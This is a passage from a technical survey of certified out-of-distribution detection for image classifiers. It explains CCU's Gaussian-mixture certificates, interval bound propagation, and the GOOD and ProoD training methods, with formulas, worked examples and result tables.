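In practice the question is usually the other way round. The user chooses an acceptable confidence, say $t/K$ with $t$ between 1 and $K$, and wants the largest ball that has this certificate. Setting the bound equal to $t/K$ and solving for $b$ gives

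$$b(R) = \frac{(t-1)\,\lambda}{K - t}.$$

The program finds $R$ by bisection, since $R$ has no simple formula and $b(R)$ never decreases as the ball grows. It keeps one radius that meets the condition and one that does not, tests the radius halfway between them, and uses it to replace the one that gave the same result.

For ten classes and $t = 1.1$, the largest allowed value of $b$ is $0.1/8.9$, or about 0.0112. In the example, radius 1 meets the condition and radius 2 does not. Radii 1.5 and 1.25 also fail, 1.125 succeeds, and further bisection converges to 1.18. Confidence stays below 11% up to a radius of 2.28, so the certified radius is only about half the true one because the bound is loose. The search takes little compute because it needs only the distances from $x_0$ to the centres and no further pass through the neural network.

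If the condition already fails at radius 0, no ball can be certified. The image is then too typical of the in-distribution under the two mixtures. Bounding the densities separately does not cause this failure, because at radius 0 both are evaluated at the same point. Meinke and Hein never encountered this case with uniform noise.

The loss of radius is similar in 3,072 dimensions. With the same two widths and a common centre, an image at distance 100 from the centre gets a certified radius of 13.5, although confidence stays below 11% up to a radius of 24.6. An image closer to the centre than about 75.4 gets no certificate at the 11% level.

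### Attacks inside the certified balls

Meinke and Hein used these balls to test ten methods on five image collections. Around each of the 200 noise images per collection, they computed the largest ball in which confidence was certified to be at most 1.1 times the uniform value, which is 1.1% for CIFAR-100 and 11% for the others. They then attacked every method inside the same balls. Each attack took 500 gradient steps towards higher confidence from each of 50 random starting points, keeping the result inside both the ellipsoidal ball and the permitted pixel range.

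An attack counted as successful if it found an image with higher confidence than the median in-distribution image. This is a severe failure, since an operator would have to reject half of all genuine images to reject any of these noise images. The table shows the success rate, followed by the AUC after the attack. ACET is the method that trains against attacks on outliers.

| Collection | Ordinary network | Outlier Exposure | ACET | CCU |
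|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% / 1.4% | 100% / 35.2% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 35.7% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| SVHN | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% | 3.0% / 96.5% | 0% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% | 0% / 99.9% | 0% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% / 0.1% | 100% / 2.5% | 3.5% / 95.8% | 0% / 100% |

Without an attack, all four methods easily separate uniform noise from in-distribution images. The ordinary network's AUC was at least 93.3% on every dataset, and Outlier Exposure's was at least 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced Outlier Exposure's AUC from 98.8% to 0. The other six methods also failed on at least one dataset, and most failed on all of them. One of the six, which trains on artificial outliers from a generative network, withstood every attack on SVHN but none on CIFAR-10.

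The comparison favours CCU because the balls are the regions where CCU's guarantee holds, and their shape comes from CCU's distance. The attack was therefore certain to have a success rate of 0 against CCU. The experiment cannot rank the methods by general robustness, but it shows that low confidence at a noise image often does not extend to the surrounding region.

A second version of ACET shows how much the shape of the region matters. Meinke and Hein trained it against attacks on uniform noise, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The test attack still succeeded for 64.5% of the noise images on CIFAR-10, 95.5% on SVHN and 96.5% on CIFAR-100, far more often than against the ACET version trained on pictures from the web. They explain that the per-pixel cubes from training overlap little with the much larger ellipsoids of the test.

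CCU's AUC of 100% is a measured value. The guaranteed AUC replaces the measured confidence on every noise image with the certified bound of 11%. On CIFAR-10, CCU's confidence was below that bound for 529 of the 10,000 test photographs, which therefore count as ranked below the noise images, and the guaranteed AUC is 94.71%. The same calculation gives 98.70% on CIFAR-100 and 99.92% on SVHN. On the two MNIST-like collections, no test image had confidence below 28%, so the guaranteed AUC remains 100%.

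In the CIFAR-10 balls, the attack never found confidence above 10.01%, the confidence of the least confident test photograph. The true maxima are therefore probably well below the certified 11%. Meinke and Hein write that CCU's guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-10 exceeds the measured AUC of every other method. This is true on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, where they report an AUC of 99.9% for ACET.

The attacks found some images that looked quite different from the original noise, so a ball might also contain real photographs, for which low confidence would be a mistake. Meinke and Hein checked all the balls and found no training or test image in any of them. The certificate already rules out most test photographs, because the classifier has more than 11% confidence on them and at most 11% anywhere in a ball. The check adds information about the images with lower confidence, such as the 529 from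 CIFAR-10.

### Conversion to per-pixel balls

To compare CCU with their method GOOD, Bitterwolf and colleagues needed CCU certificates for $l_\infty$ balls of radius $\epsilon$, which are cubes. A CCU certificate covers an ellipsoid, so it also holds for a cube if the ellipsoid contains it.

Let $s_{\min}^2$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, so that $s_{\min}$ is the standard deviation in the direction where the images vary least. The distance $d$ divides each part of a difference by the standard deviation in its direction. None of these is smaller than $s_{\min}$, hence

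$$d(x, x_0) \le \frac{\|x - x_0\|}{s_{\min}} \le \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{D}}{s_{\min}},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. The second step holds because the corners of the cube, its most distant points, are at Euclidean distance $\epsilon\sqrt{D}$ from the centre. A radius of $R = \epsilon\sqrt{D}/s_{\min}$ is therefore enough. The appendix of Bitterwolf and colleagues names the largest eigenvalue of $C$ in this formula. The correct constant uses the smallest one or, equivalently, the largest eigenvalue of the inverse matrix.

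A chessboard pattern shows why the radius gets so large. Brightening every other pixel by 0.01 and darkening the rest by 0.01 is hardly visible, but this change has Euclidean length $0.01\sqrt{D}$, and neighbouring pixels in photographs rarely alternate like this. If the chessboard is the direction of least variation, the change reaches the upper limit exactly.

The required radius grows with the square root of the dimension. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and, for illustration, $s_{\min} = 0.01$, the radius must be 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The certified radius in the 3,072-dimensional example above was only 13.5. An ellipsoid with that radius is guaranteed to contain a cube of radius 0.0024, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file.

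As a result, the converted upper bounds exceeded the highest confidence on any in-distribution test image, so CCU's guaranteed AUC was 0 even for uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the result for noise to the mismatch between the two distance measures, and their attacks support this explanation. When they attacked the same CCU models with per-pixel changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.03 on SVHN and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the adversarial AUC on noise stayed at 100%. Confidence in the cubes around noise is probably low, but the bounds from the Gaussian mixtures do not prove it.

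### Photographs as outliers

Photographs lack certificates for a different reason. The table shows Bitterwolf and colleagues' results for a CCU model trained on CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 0.01.

| Outliers | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.1% | 14.8% | 0% |
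| Classrooms (LSUN) | 99.3% | 38.2% | 0% |

No guarantee can exceed the adversarial AUC, so no proof method could guarantee CCU an AUC above 14.8% on house numbers. CCU itself is vulnerable there, and a better conversion between distances would not change that.

This vulnerability is consistent with the model's structure. If the mixtures give an outlier photograph a $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ close to 1, the combined model behaves like its softmax classifier alone. Low confidence then depends on what this classifier learned from the training outliers, and the model is no better protected against small changes to the image than Outlier Exposure is. In the chimpanzee experiment, the same altered image made both the Outlier Exposure network and CCU overconfident.

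Density models of pixel values are known to handle such outliers poorly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) explains why models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher density to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 itself. The two datasets have roughly the same mean pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so its images lie inside the region occupied by CIFAR-10. Moving any image's pixel values closer to medium grey also raises its density.

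That analysis concerns deep generative models. CCU also divides by an outlier density, which could in principle correct the error, but the condition on the widths makes this harder. It makes the outlier density far lower than the in-distribution density near the centre of a narrow in-distribution component, by a factor of $2^{3072}$ in the example above. Uniform noise avoids the problem because its fine detail places it well outside the in-distribution.

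The 2023 dissertation *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers*, which presents this approach alongside later ones, states that the approach's guarantees cover only very specific kinds of change and only data that are very easy to distinguish from the in-distribution. Easy outliers can still matter, because a detector that does well on other outliers may accept them. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) tested detectors for the large photograph collection ImageNet on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image. They set each detector to accept 95% of in-distribution images and counted a test as failed if it also accepted more than 10% of the synthetic ones. One detector, based on distances between the internal features of a pretrained ConvNeXt network, did well on outlier photographs but accepted every completely black, white or grey image.

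A good score on photographs therefore does not ensure that a detector rejects trivial inputs, and a proof for one kind of trivial input has some value. But a broken or covered camera can also produce a plain grey frame. Unlike noise, this frame has no variation, so a Gaussian mixture probably places it even deeper inside the in-distribution than an image of a house number.

The outliers that cause the most trouble are real objects. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed over three million small items with a prototype of an industrial sorting machine. In one of their tasks, a classifier must recognize seven classes of almond products and reject everything else, including glass and stones. They put synthetic images in a separate category from near, far and extreme outliers. None of the 22 detection methods they tested has a certificate. They conclude that reliable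 detection remains unsolved even for the far and extreme outliers, which look easy.

If only noise had to be detected, a much simpler detector would provably work even when every pixel changes slightly. In uniform noise, the root-mean-square difference between neighbouring pixels is about 0.41, far more than in most photographs. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01 can lower this difference by at most 0.02. A detector that rejects every image with a difference above 0.35 would therefore reject practically every uniform noise image of CIFAR-10 size, together with its whole $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01.

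## Certified boxes around natural outlier images from interval bounds

The noise detector's proof is short because the detector uses a single quantity, which small pixel changes can move only slightly. A classifier for photographs has many thousands of units in several layers, each depending on the layer before. Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the same kind of reasoning layer by layer. It calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value as the pixels vary within the $l_\infty$ ball, then uses the last layer's bounds to derive an upper bound on confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues used IBP both to train and to certify their GOOD classifiers, which were the first with certificates of low confidence around photographs from a task similar to the one they were trained on.

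### Passing limits through the layers

The calculation starts with a box that bounds every pixel value between $x - \epsilon$ and $x + \epsilon$, with these limits clipped to $[0, 1]$ so that the box contains only valid images. Each layer then multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$ and applies the ReLU function.

An input with a positive weight raises the result as it grows, and an input with a negative weight lowers it. The largest possible result therefore combines the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. For the smallest possible result it is the other way round. Let $W^+$ be the matrix $W$ with all negative entries set to zero, and $W^-$ the matrix with all positive entries set to zero. If $\underline{z}_{k-1}$ and $\overline{z}_{k-1}$ are the lower and upper limits of layer $k-1$, the limits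 of layer $k$ are

$$\overline{z}_k = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_k^+\, \overline{z}_{k-1} + W_k^-\, \underline{z}_{k-1} + b_k\bigr),$$

$$\underline{z}_k = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_k^+\, \underline{z}_{k-1} + W_k^-\, \overline{z}_{k-1} + b_k\bigr).$$

The ReLU function never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives valid limits for its output. Convolutions, the usual layers of image classifiers, are affine maps, so the same formulas cover them. Meinke and colleagues print the formulas correctly, but Bitterwolf and colleagues misprint the second line with upper limits in both terms.

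Bitterwolf and colleagues took the method from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which represents each interval by a centre $\mu$ and a half-width $r$. An affine layer turns the centre into $W\mu + b$ and the half-width into $|W|\,r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This form gives the same limits with two matrix multiplications instead of four, so bounding the network's output over a box takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

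### From logit differences to a confidence bound

Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, because

$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-(f_k - f_l)}}.$$

An upper bound on $p_k$ therefore requires an upper limit on $f_k - f_l$ for every other class $l$. Subtracting the lower limit of $f_l$ from the upper limit of $f_k$ gives a valid but loose limit. Suppose that $f_k = 5h$ and $f_l = 5h - 0.1$, where the unit $h$ can take any value between 0 and 1. The difference is always 0.1, but subtracting the separate limits gives $5 - (-0.1) = 5.1$. With two classes, the confidence bound would be 99.4% instead of 52.5%.

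Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by merging the subtraction with the last layer. The last layer is affine, so the difference between two logits is also an affine function of the last hidden units. Let $w_k$ be the weights of logit $k$, let $b_k$ now be its constant, and let $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$ be the limits of the last hidden layer. The upper limit on the difference is

$$u_{kl} = (w_k - w_l)^+ \cdot \overline{z} + (w_k - w_l)^- \cdot \underline{z} + b_k - b_l.$$

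Ten classes give 90 of these limits, plus ten differences between a logit and itself, which are zero. For every input in the box,

$$\text{confidence} \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

The 22.7% certificate for the chimpanzee photograph would follow, for example, if no logit could exceed another by more than 0.97 anywhere in the box. The formula can overestimate the maximum confidence even when every $u_{kl}$ is exact, because it combines class $k$'s greatest leads over the other classes as if they all occurred at the same point.

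### A network with two inputs

A small network shows where most of the imprecision comes from. It has two inputs, two classes and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad f_1 - f_2 = h_1 + h_2.$$

At the point (0.5, 0.5), both hidden units are zero and each class has a probability of 50%. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each input can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

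| Quantity | Limits from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| $h_1$ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| $f_1 - f_2$ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Highest confidence | 0.599 | 0.550 |

The limits on each hidden unit are exact. The two units are never active together, because $h_1$ is positive only when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$. IBP loses this connection because it stores a separate interval for each unit. Its upper limit of 0.4 comes from setting $h_1 = h_2 = 0.2$, which no input produces.

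Other methods keep some of the lost information. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes one that solves an optimisation problem for each limit, with the dependencies between units as constraints. This can give tighter limits, but it replaces a simple multiplication with a separate calculation for every unit.

The relative error remains when the box is smaller. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, IBP bounds the logit difference by 0.04, which is still twice the true maximum of 0.02. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives the general result for the margin between one class and its closest rival. As the box shrinks, the ratio of the margin loss computed by IBP to the true first-order loss approaches a constant of at least 1.

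### Why the error grows with depth

IBP computes each layer's box from the previous layer's box, including combinations of values that no input can produce, and usually adds more of them. For example, suppose a layer maps two values $a$ and $b$ to $a + b$ and $a - b$. Two such layers in a row give $2a$ and $2b$, so an input interval of half-width $\epsilon$ should grow to $2\epsilon$. IBP doubles the half-width at every layer, so it gives $4\epsilon$. After ten layers, the true half-width is $32\epsilon$, while IBP gives $1{,}024\epsilon$.

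*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the true output intervals with those from IBP for networks without ReLU units. The true half-widths are the row sums of $|W_L \cdots W_1|\,\epsilon$, and the IBP half-widths are the row sums of $|W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon$. IBP takes the absolute value of each weight matrix before multiplying, so it loses the cancellation between positive and negative contributions that can occur in the true half-widths.

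They call the ratio of the true half-width to the IBP half-width tightness, so a value of 1 means the limits are exact. For two layers with random weights and 500 hidden units between them, tightness is about 0.056, which makes the limits about 18 times too wide. For six layers of this width, tightness is at most $0.056^3$, and the limits are over 5,000 times too wide. In their measurements on untrained ReLU networks, tightness also falls exponentially with depth and more slowly with width.

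However, training that penalises wide limits can move a network from its random starting weights towards weights for which IBP is almost exact. Mao and colleagues trained the same small CIFAR-10 network in different ways to keep its labels stable when each pixel changes by up to 8/255. The network's tightness was 0.007 after training against attacks and 0.977 after training with IBP. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with a much slower solver that aims for exact answers. On an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, with pixel changes of the same size, IBP failed to rule out a wrong label for 68.44% of test images and the solver failed for 67.96%.

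These results concern stable labels around in-distribution images, but the formulas are the same for outliers. The results explain why Bitterwolf and colleagues chose such a crude method. More precise bounds often produce worse networks when used in training, and Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to harder optimisation problems.

### Training on the certified bound

GOOD stands for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. Like Outlier Exposure, it trains a single network on $N$ labelled images $x_i$ and $M$ training outliers $z_j$. The difference is that the outlier term penalises the certified bound for the whole box instead of the confidence at its centre:

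$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{CE}}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L_{\text{CUB}}(z_j; \epsilon)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $L_{\text{CUB}}$ is the confidence upper bound loss, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the outliers. The labelled images have no boxes because GOOD is not designed to make their labels stable.

Early in training the limits $u_{kl}$ are so large that minimising the confidence bound fails numerically, so Bitterwolf and colleagues train with a simpler bound. Let $a$ be the largest $u_{kl}$. Each of the $K$ terms in the denominator of the confidence bound is at least $e^{-a}$, so confidence is at most $e^a/K$. In the example with two inputs, $a$ is 0.4, and the simpler bound is 0.746 while the original bound is 0.599. Both bounds have the same ideal solution, in which all logits are equal throughout the box. The published certificates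 use the original, tighter bound.

The value of $a$ can still be several orders of magnitude larger than the loss on the labelled images, which would then have almost no influence. A logarithm reduces the imbalance:

$$L_{\text{CUB}} = \log\left(\frac{a^2}{2} + 1\right)$$

| Largest limit $a$ | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 3.93 | 0.196 |
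| 1,000 | 13.1 | 0.002 |

For comparison, guessing among ten classes gives a classification loss of 2.3. For large $a$, the slope of the loss is about $2/a$, which stops an outlier with enormous limits from dominating the update. For small $a$, the loss is close to $a^2/2$, so training continues to tighten limits that are already fairly good.

The logarithm alone does not make training reliable. If the full outlier loss is present from the start, training for SVHN or CIFAR-10 gets permanently stuck with a network that gives uniform confidence to every input, which has perfect certificates but cannot classify. Bitterwolf and colleagues avoid this by making the task harder gradually. They start with a network that already has low confidence on outliers but no certificates, and train it for 900 passes through the labelled images. They increase the radius $\epsilon$ steadily until pass 204 and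 the weight $\kappa$ until pass 298. Gowal and colleagues had also found that the radius needed to increase gradually.

### Certifying only the easier outliers

The training outliers are 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators collected by searching the web for nouns. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of that collection. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed them, but other pictures of dogs, ships and trucks remained among the supposed outliers.

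This creates a conflict for a CIFAR-10 classifier. One part of the loss rewards high confidence on a labelled dog, while the other penalises high confidence on any image in a box around a very similar dog. A network that cannot tell the two pictures apart cannot satisfy both. Because the loss heavily penalises any outlier with a high upper bound, training lowers confidence on real CIFAR-10 photographs as well.

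The quantile version of GOOD does not train for certificates on the hardest outliers. Each training step sorts 128 outliers by their certified loss. GOOD₈₀ keeps this loss for the 102 outliers where it is lowest. For the other 26, it sets the box radius to zero, so training still lowers confidence at these images but not throughout a box around them. GOOD₁₀₀ uses boxes for all outliers, while GOOD₀ uses none and resembles Outlier Exposure.

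With this sorting, nobody has to find the misplaced dog pictures by hand. In an example batch near the end of CIFAR-10 training, the pictures without boxes included some of objects from CIFAR-10 classes. But the sorting also exempts difficult genuine outliers, for which a certificate would be most useful.

Raising the share of certified outliers lowers the classifier's confidence on its own task. Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 test photographs was 81.0% for GOOD₀, 64.1% for GOOD₈₀ and 53.1% for GOOD₉₅. Going from GOOD₈₀ to GOOD₁₀₀ also reduced the ordinary AUC against CIFAR-100 from 85.6% to 70.0%, and Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD₈₀ the best compromise for CIFAR-10. House numbers and handwritten digits rarely look like photographs from the web, so low confidence on outliers conflicts much less with confidence on those tasks, and GOOD₁₀₀ gave the best overall results for them.

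### Guaranteed AUCs on other outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the classifiers on outlier datasets not used in training. The table shows the mean confidence at the test images, the mean certified bound for the boxes around them, and the guaranteed AUC.

| Classifier and radius | Outliers | Mean confidence | Mean certified bound | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, GOOD₁₀₀, 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 10.7% | 16.7% | 97.3% |
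| | CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 14.5% | 98.1% |
| | Classrooms (LSUN) | 10.1% | 12.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 23.1% | 64.4% | 42.3% |
| | SVHN | 13.3% | 67.5% | 38.0% |
| | Classrooms (LSUN) | 13.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| MNIST, GOOD₁₀₀, 0.3 | Grey CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 11.0% | 99.4% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 10.8% | 40.8% | 78.0% |
| | Handwritten letters | 27.1% | 99.2% | 3.3% |

The SVHN classifier's guarantees are close to perfect. Its mean confidence on house numbers is 91.5%, far above the mean upper bounds on its confidence for photographs, even though each pixel may change by more than seven of the 255 brightness steps. The certificates remain useful at a radius of 0.06, twice the one used in training, where the guaranteed AUC is 80.6% against CIFAR-100 and 82.9% against CIFAR-10.

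The guarantees are much weaker for CIFAR-10. The mean bound for CIFAR-100 photographs is 64.4%, about the same as the classifier's mean confidence on real CIFAR-10 photographs. Two of the three guaranteed AUCs are below 50%, the value for random guessing, so the certificates alone don't show that the classifier can separate the two kinds of image under attack. Individual certificates can still be strong, like the one for the chimpanzee.

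Even these weak guarantees show that GOOD₈₀ has a higher worst-case AUC than Outlier Exposure on these images. Attacks lowered Outlier Exposure's AUC to 11.0% on CIFAR-100, 3.7% on SVHN and 20.0% on the classrooms, all below GOOD₈₀'s guaranteed AUCs, so a stronger attack or tighter proof could not reverse this order. The attacks used at most 1,000 images from each dataset, which adds a small uncertainty, but the gaps are large. The comparison with ACET is inconclusive because its AUCs under attack are higher than GOOD₈₀'s guarantees.

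Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) re-evaluated a pretrained CIFAR-10 GOOD classifier in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. At the same radius of 0.01, the classifier's guaranteed AUC averaged 57.5% over their outlier datasets. This is higher than most values above, probably because their datasets include two kinds of random noise, which is easy to certify (GOOD₈₀'s guaranteed AUC on uniform noise was 95.3% in the original evaluation). Franco and colleagues describe GOOD's bounds as loose.

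The handwritten letters are the clearest failure. GOOD₁₀₀ separates them from digits with an ordinary AUC of 99.0%, although it saw no pictures from this dataset in training, but the mean certified bound on its confidence is 99.2%, which excludes almost nothing. Imprecise bounds are only part of the reason. The attacks reduced the AUC to 53.8%, so no proof could guarantee a higher value. With a radius of 0.3, an attacker can fade a pen stroke by almost a third and add grey strokes elsewhere, which may make some letters resemble digits.

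The low guaranteed AUC probably comes from the thin pen strokes that handwritten characters share with digits, rather than from the shapes of letters in general. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, has an ordinary AUC of 98.6% but a guaranteed AUC of 1.8%. The guaranteed AUC is 99.3% for notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in computer fonts.

### Proof for each box, measurement for new datasets

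The formulas give one proven bound for the box around each tested image. The guaranteed AUC of 97.3% combines 10,000 such bounds for CIFAR-100 with the measured confidences on 26,032 house-number images. It holds for these images.

The expectation that other photographs will also have low bounds is empirical. For photographs from the same dataset, it is an inference from a sample, like any estimate of test accuracy. For a new kind of outlier, it also depends on whether the training outliers prepared the network for it. A user can calculate the bound for any new image, but the result doesn't show whether the image is an outlier. A low bound shows only that confidence is low throughout the box, which could also be true of an unusual photograph of a dog.

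A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues, mainly objected that the submitted version's term "worst-case detection" was misleading, because the worst case covers only boxes around particular images. In principle, GOOD might provide no extra protection on a new outlier dataset. After the discussion, the reviewer added that the training outliers may not be representative of those encountered in use, whereas a classifier trained on labelled images only has to generalise to new samples from the same source.

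The authors accepted the point and replied that the transfer of guarantees to other datasets is an empirical observation that cannot be proved, as is also true of certified robustness on in-distribution images. The comparison is fair for new samples, but it does not address the reviewer's distinction, since outliers can come from any source. The reviewer was nevertheless impressed by how well the guarantees carried over in the experiments and raised the paper's score from 5 to 8.

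The reviewer also asked whether a guaranteed AUC of 0 for the other methods meant that they were less robust or only that IBP could not certify them. The authors repeatedly divided the box radius by ten, and the guaranteed AUC first rose above 0 at a radius of one millionth for ACET and one ten-millionth for Outlier Exposure. Boxes this small contain almost nothing but the original image, so for networks trained without IBP, a guaranteed AUC of 0 at ordinary radii gives no information about robustness.

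The experiments provide some evidence of how far the guarantees transfer, though CIFAR-100 is a weak test because it and the training outliers both come from Tiny Images. Meinke and colleagues later retrained GOOD₈₀ for CIFAR-10 with OpenImages instead, after others had criticised Tiny Images for its offensive class labels. The guaranteed AUCs all rose, to 47.1% on CIFAR-100, 43.4% on SVHN and 70.6% on the classrooms. A shared source therefore does not explain the original results, although the retrained network was less accurate.

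For house numbers, GOOD₈₀ had guaranteed AUCs between 87.7% and 96.7% on the three photograph datasets in the table, but only 3.9% on noise blurred to remove its fine grain. GOOD₁₀₀ reached 73.5% on the same noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that the noise is difficult because house numbers are similarly smooth. GOOD₈₀'s ordinary AUC on this noise was still 96.8%, so, as with the handwritten letters, low confidence at the images themselves carried over much better than the certificates did. Good guarantees on photographs are therefore weak evidence of good guarantees on outliers that share a conspicuous feature with the in-distribution.

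### Shallow networks and few classes

GOOD has to certify the same network that classifies the images, so the limits of IBP also apply to the classifier. The CIFAR-10 classifier has eight layers with weights, and Meinke and colleagues say that GOOD is restricted to shallow networks because the bounds get looser with depth. The conference's meta-review asked Bitterwolf and colleagues to state clearly that they could not train deeper models, although they had trained a 20-layer network with lower guaranteed AUCs.

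Having more classes adds to the difficulty, since ten classes require 90 bounds on logit differences and a hundred require 9,900. When Meinke and colleagues trained GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the settings that had worked for CIFAR-10, test accuracy was below 25%.

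## A separate certified detector attached to an ordinary classifier

ProoD avoids GOOD's restriction to shallow classifiers by using two networks. Only the small detector, which estimates $p(\text{in} \mid x)$, needs a certificate. Any classifier can assign the labels, and the mixture formula combines the two outputs.

### One bound for all classes

The upper bound on confidence that follows from the mixture formula holds at every point of a ball, so for the $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$

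$$\max_{\|u - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} p(y \mid u) \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K} \max_{\|u - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} p(\text{in} \mid u).$$

The detector's output $1/(1 + e^{-g(u)})$ increases with the score $g(u)$, so an upper bound $\overline{g}(x)$ on the score over the ball is enough to certify an upper bound on the output there. IBP provides $\overline{g}(x)$.

Suppose the detector's last hidden layer has two units and the score is $g = 3 - 2h_1 - h_2$. IBP bounds $h_1$ between 1.5 and 2 and $h_2$ between 1.4 and 3. Both weights are negative, so the lower limits give the upper bound on the score, $3 - 2 \cdot 1.5 - 1.4 = -1.4$. The detector's output is then at most 0.2, and with ten classes confidence is at most $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.2 = 0.28$ anywhere in the ball.

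The bound allows for the worst possible classifier. If a classifier's largest probability were only 15% where the detector's output is highest, the combined model's confidence there would be 11%, but the certificate would still be 28%.

GOOD has to bound every logit difference, because any class might have the highest logit somewhere in the ball. ProoD's confidence bound doesn't depend on the classifier's logits, so an upper bound on the detector's score is enough, regardless of the number of classes.

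The classifier can therefore be a standard deep network. Meinke and colleagues use an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a 50-layer one for Restricted ImageNet, a set of high-resolution photographs of nine types of animal. The detector for the CIFAR datasets has only five layers with weights and about three million parameters. It takes up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for GOOD's network.

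ProoD's guarantee of low confidence far from the data does not specify how far is enough. In the preprint of *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein mention a simple way to add such a distance by multiplying $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ by a factor that shrinks with distance from the training data, but they preferred not to impose this.

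### Training the detector

The detector learns to tell $N$ in-distribution images $x_i$ from $M$ training outliers $z_j$. Its loss is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\bigl(1 + e^{-g(x_i)}\bigr) + \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log\bigl(1 + e^{\overline{g}(z_j)}\bigr).$$

This is the usual loss for a two-class problem, except that $\overline{g}(z_j)$ replaces $g(z_j)$. The loss for an outlier therefore increases with the IBP upper limit on the detector's score in the ball around that outlier. It is 0.22 for a limit of −1.4 and 3.05 for a limit of 3. As in GOOD, the loss uses no ball around in-distribution images.

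The training outliers for the CIFAR detectors come from OpenImages, a large collection of web photographs. For Restricted ImageNet, they are the ImageNet training photographs that show none of the nine animal types. The radius is 0.01 throughout.

Some precautions from GOOD remain necessary. Meinke and colleagues gradually raise the radius and the weight of the outlier term over the first 300 of 1,000 passes through the CIFAR data. They also start the constant term of the output layer at 3. Because that layer's weights are negative, the score can never exceed this constant, and a constant of 0 would keep every image's probability at or below one half.

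Meinke and colleagues found that training the detector was much more stable than training GOOD, and that 100 passes would have been enough for the CIFAR datasets. They also dropped GOOD's extra logarithm and did not sort outliers into easier and harder ones, as GOOD does.

### Training the classifier through the combined output

Once the detector is finished, Meinke and colleagues freeze it and train the classifier. They use the Outlier Exposure loss, but apply it to the combined probabilities $p(k \mid x)$ instead of the classifier's own:

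$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid z_j)$$

They call this semi-joint training because the loss involves both networks but training updates only the classifier. The certificate depends on the detector alone, so changes to the classifier cannot weaken it. Training the detector further with this loss could loosen its bounds, because the loss is computed only on the images themselves and not on the balls around them.

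When the classifier is trained through the combined output, it learns mainly from outliers that the detector fails to recognise. Suppose a ten-class classifier assigns an outlier entirely to one class. If the detector's output is 0.2, the combined probabilities are 0.28 for that class and 0.08 for each of the others, and the outlier's loss is only 0.10 above its minimum. If the detector's output is 0.95, the loss is 2.47 above the minimum.

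### The bias shift

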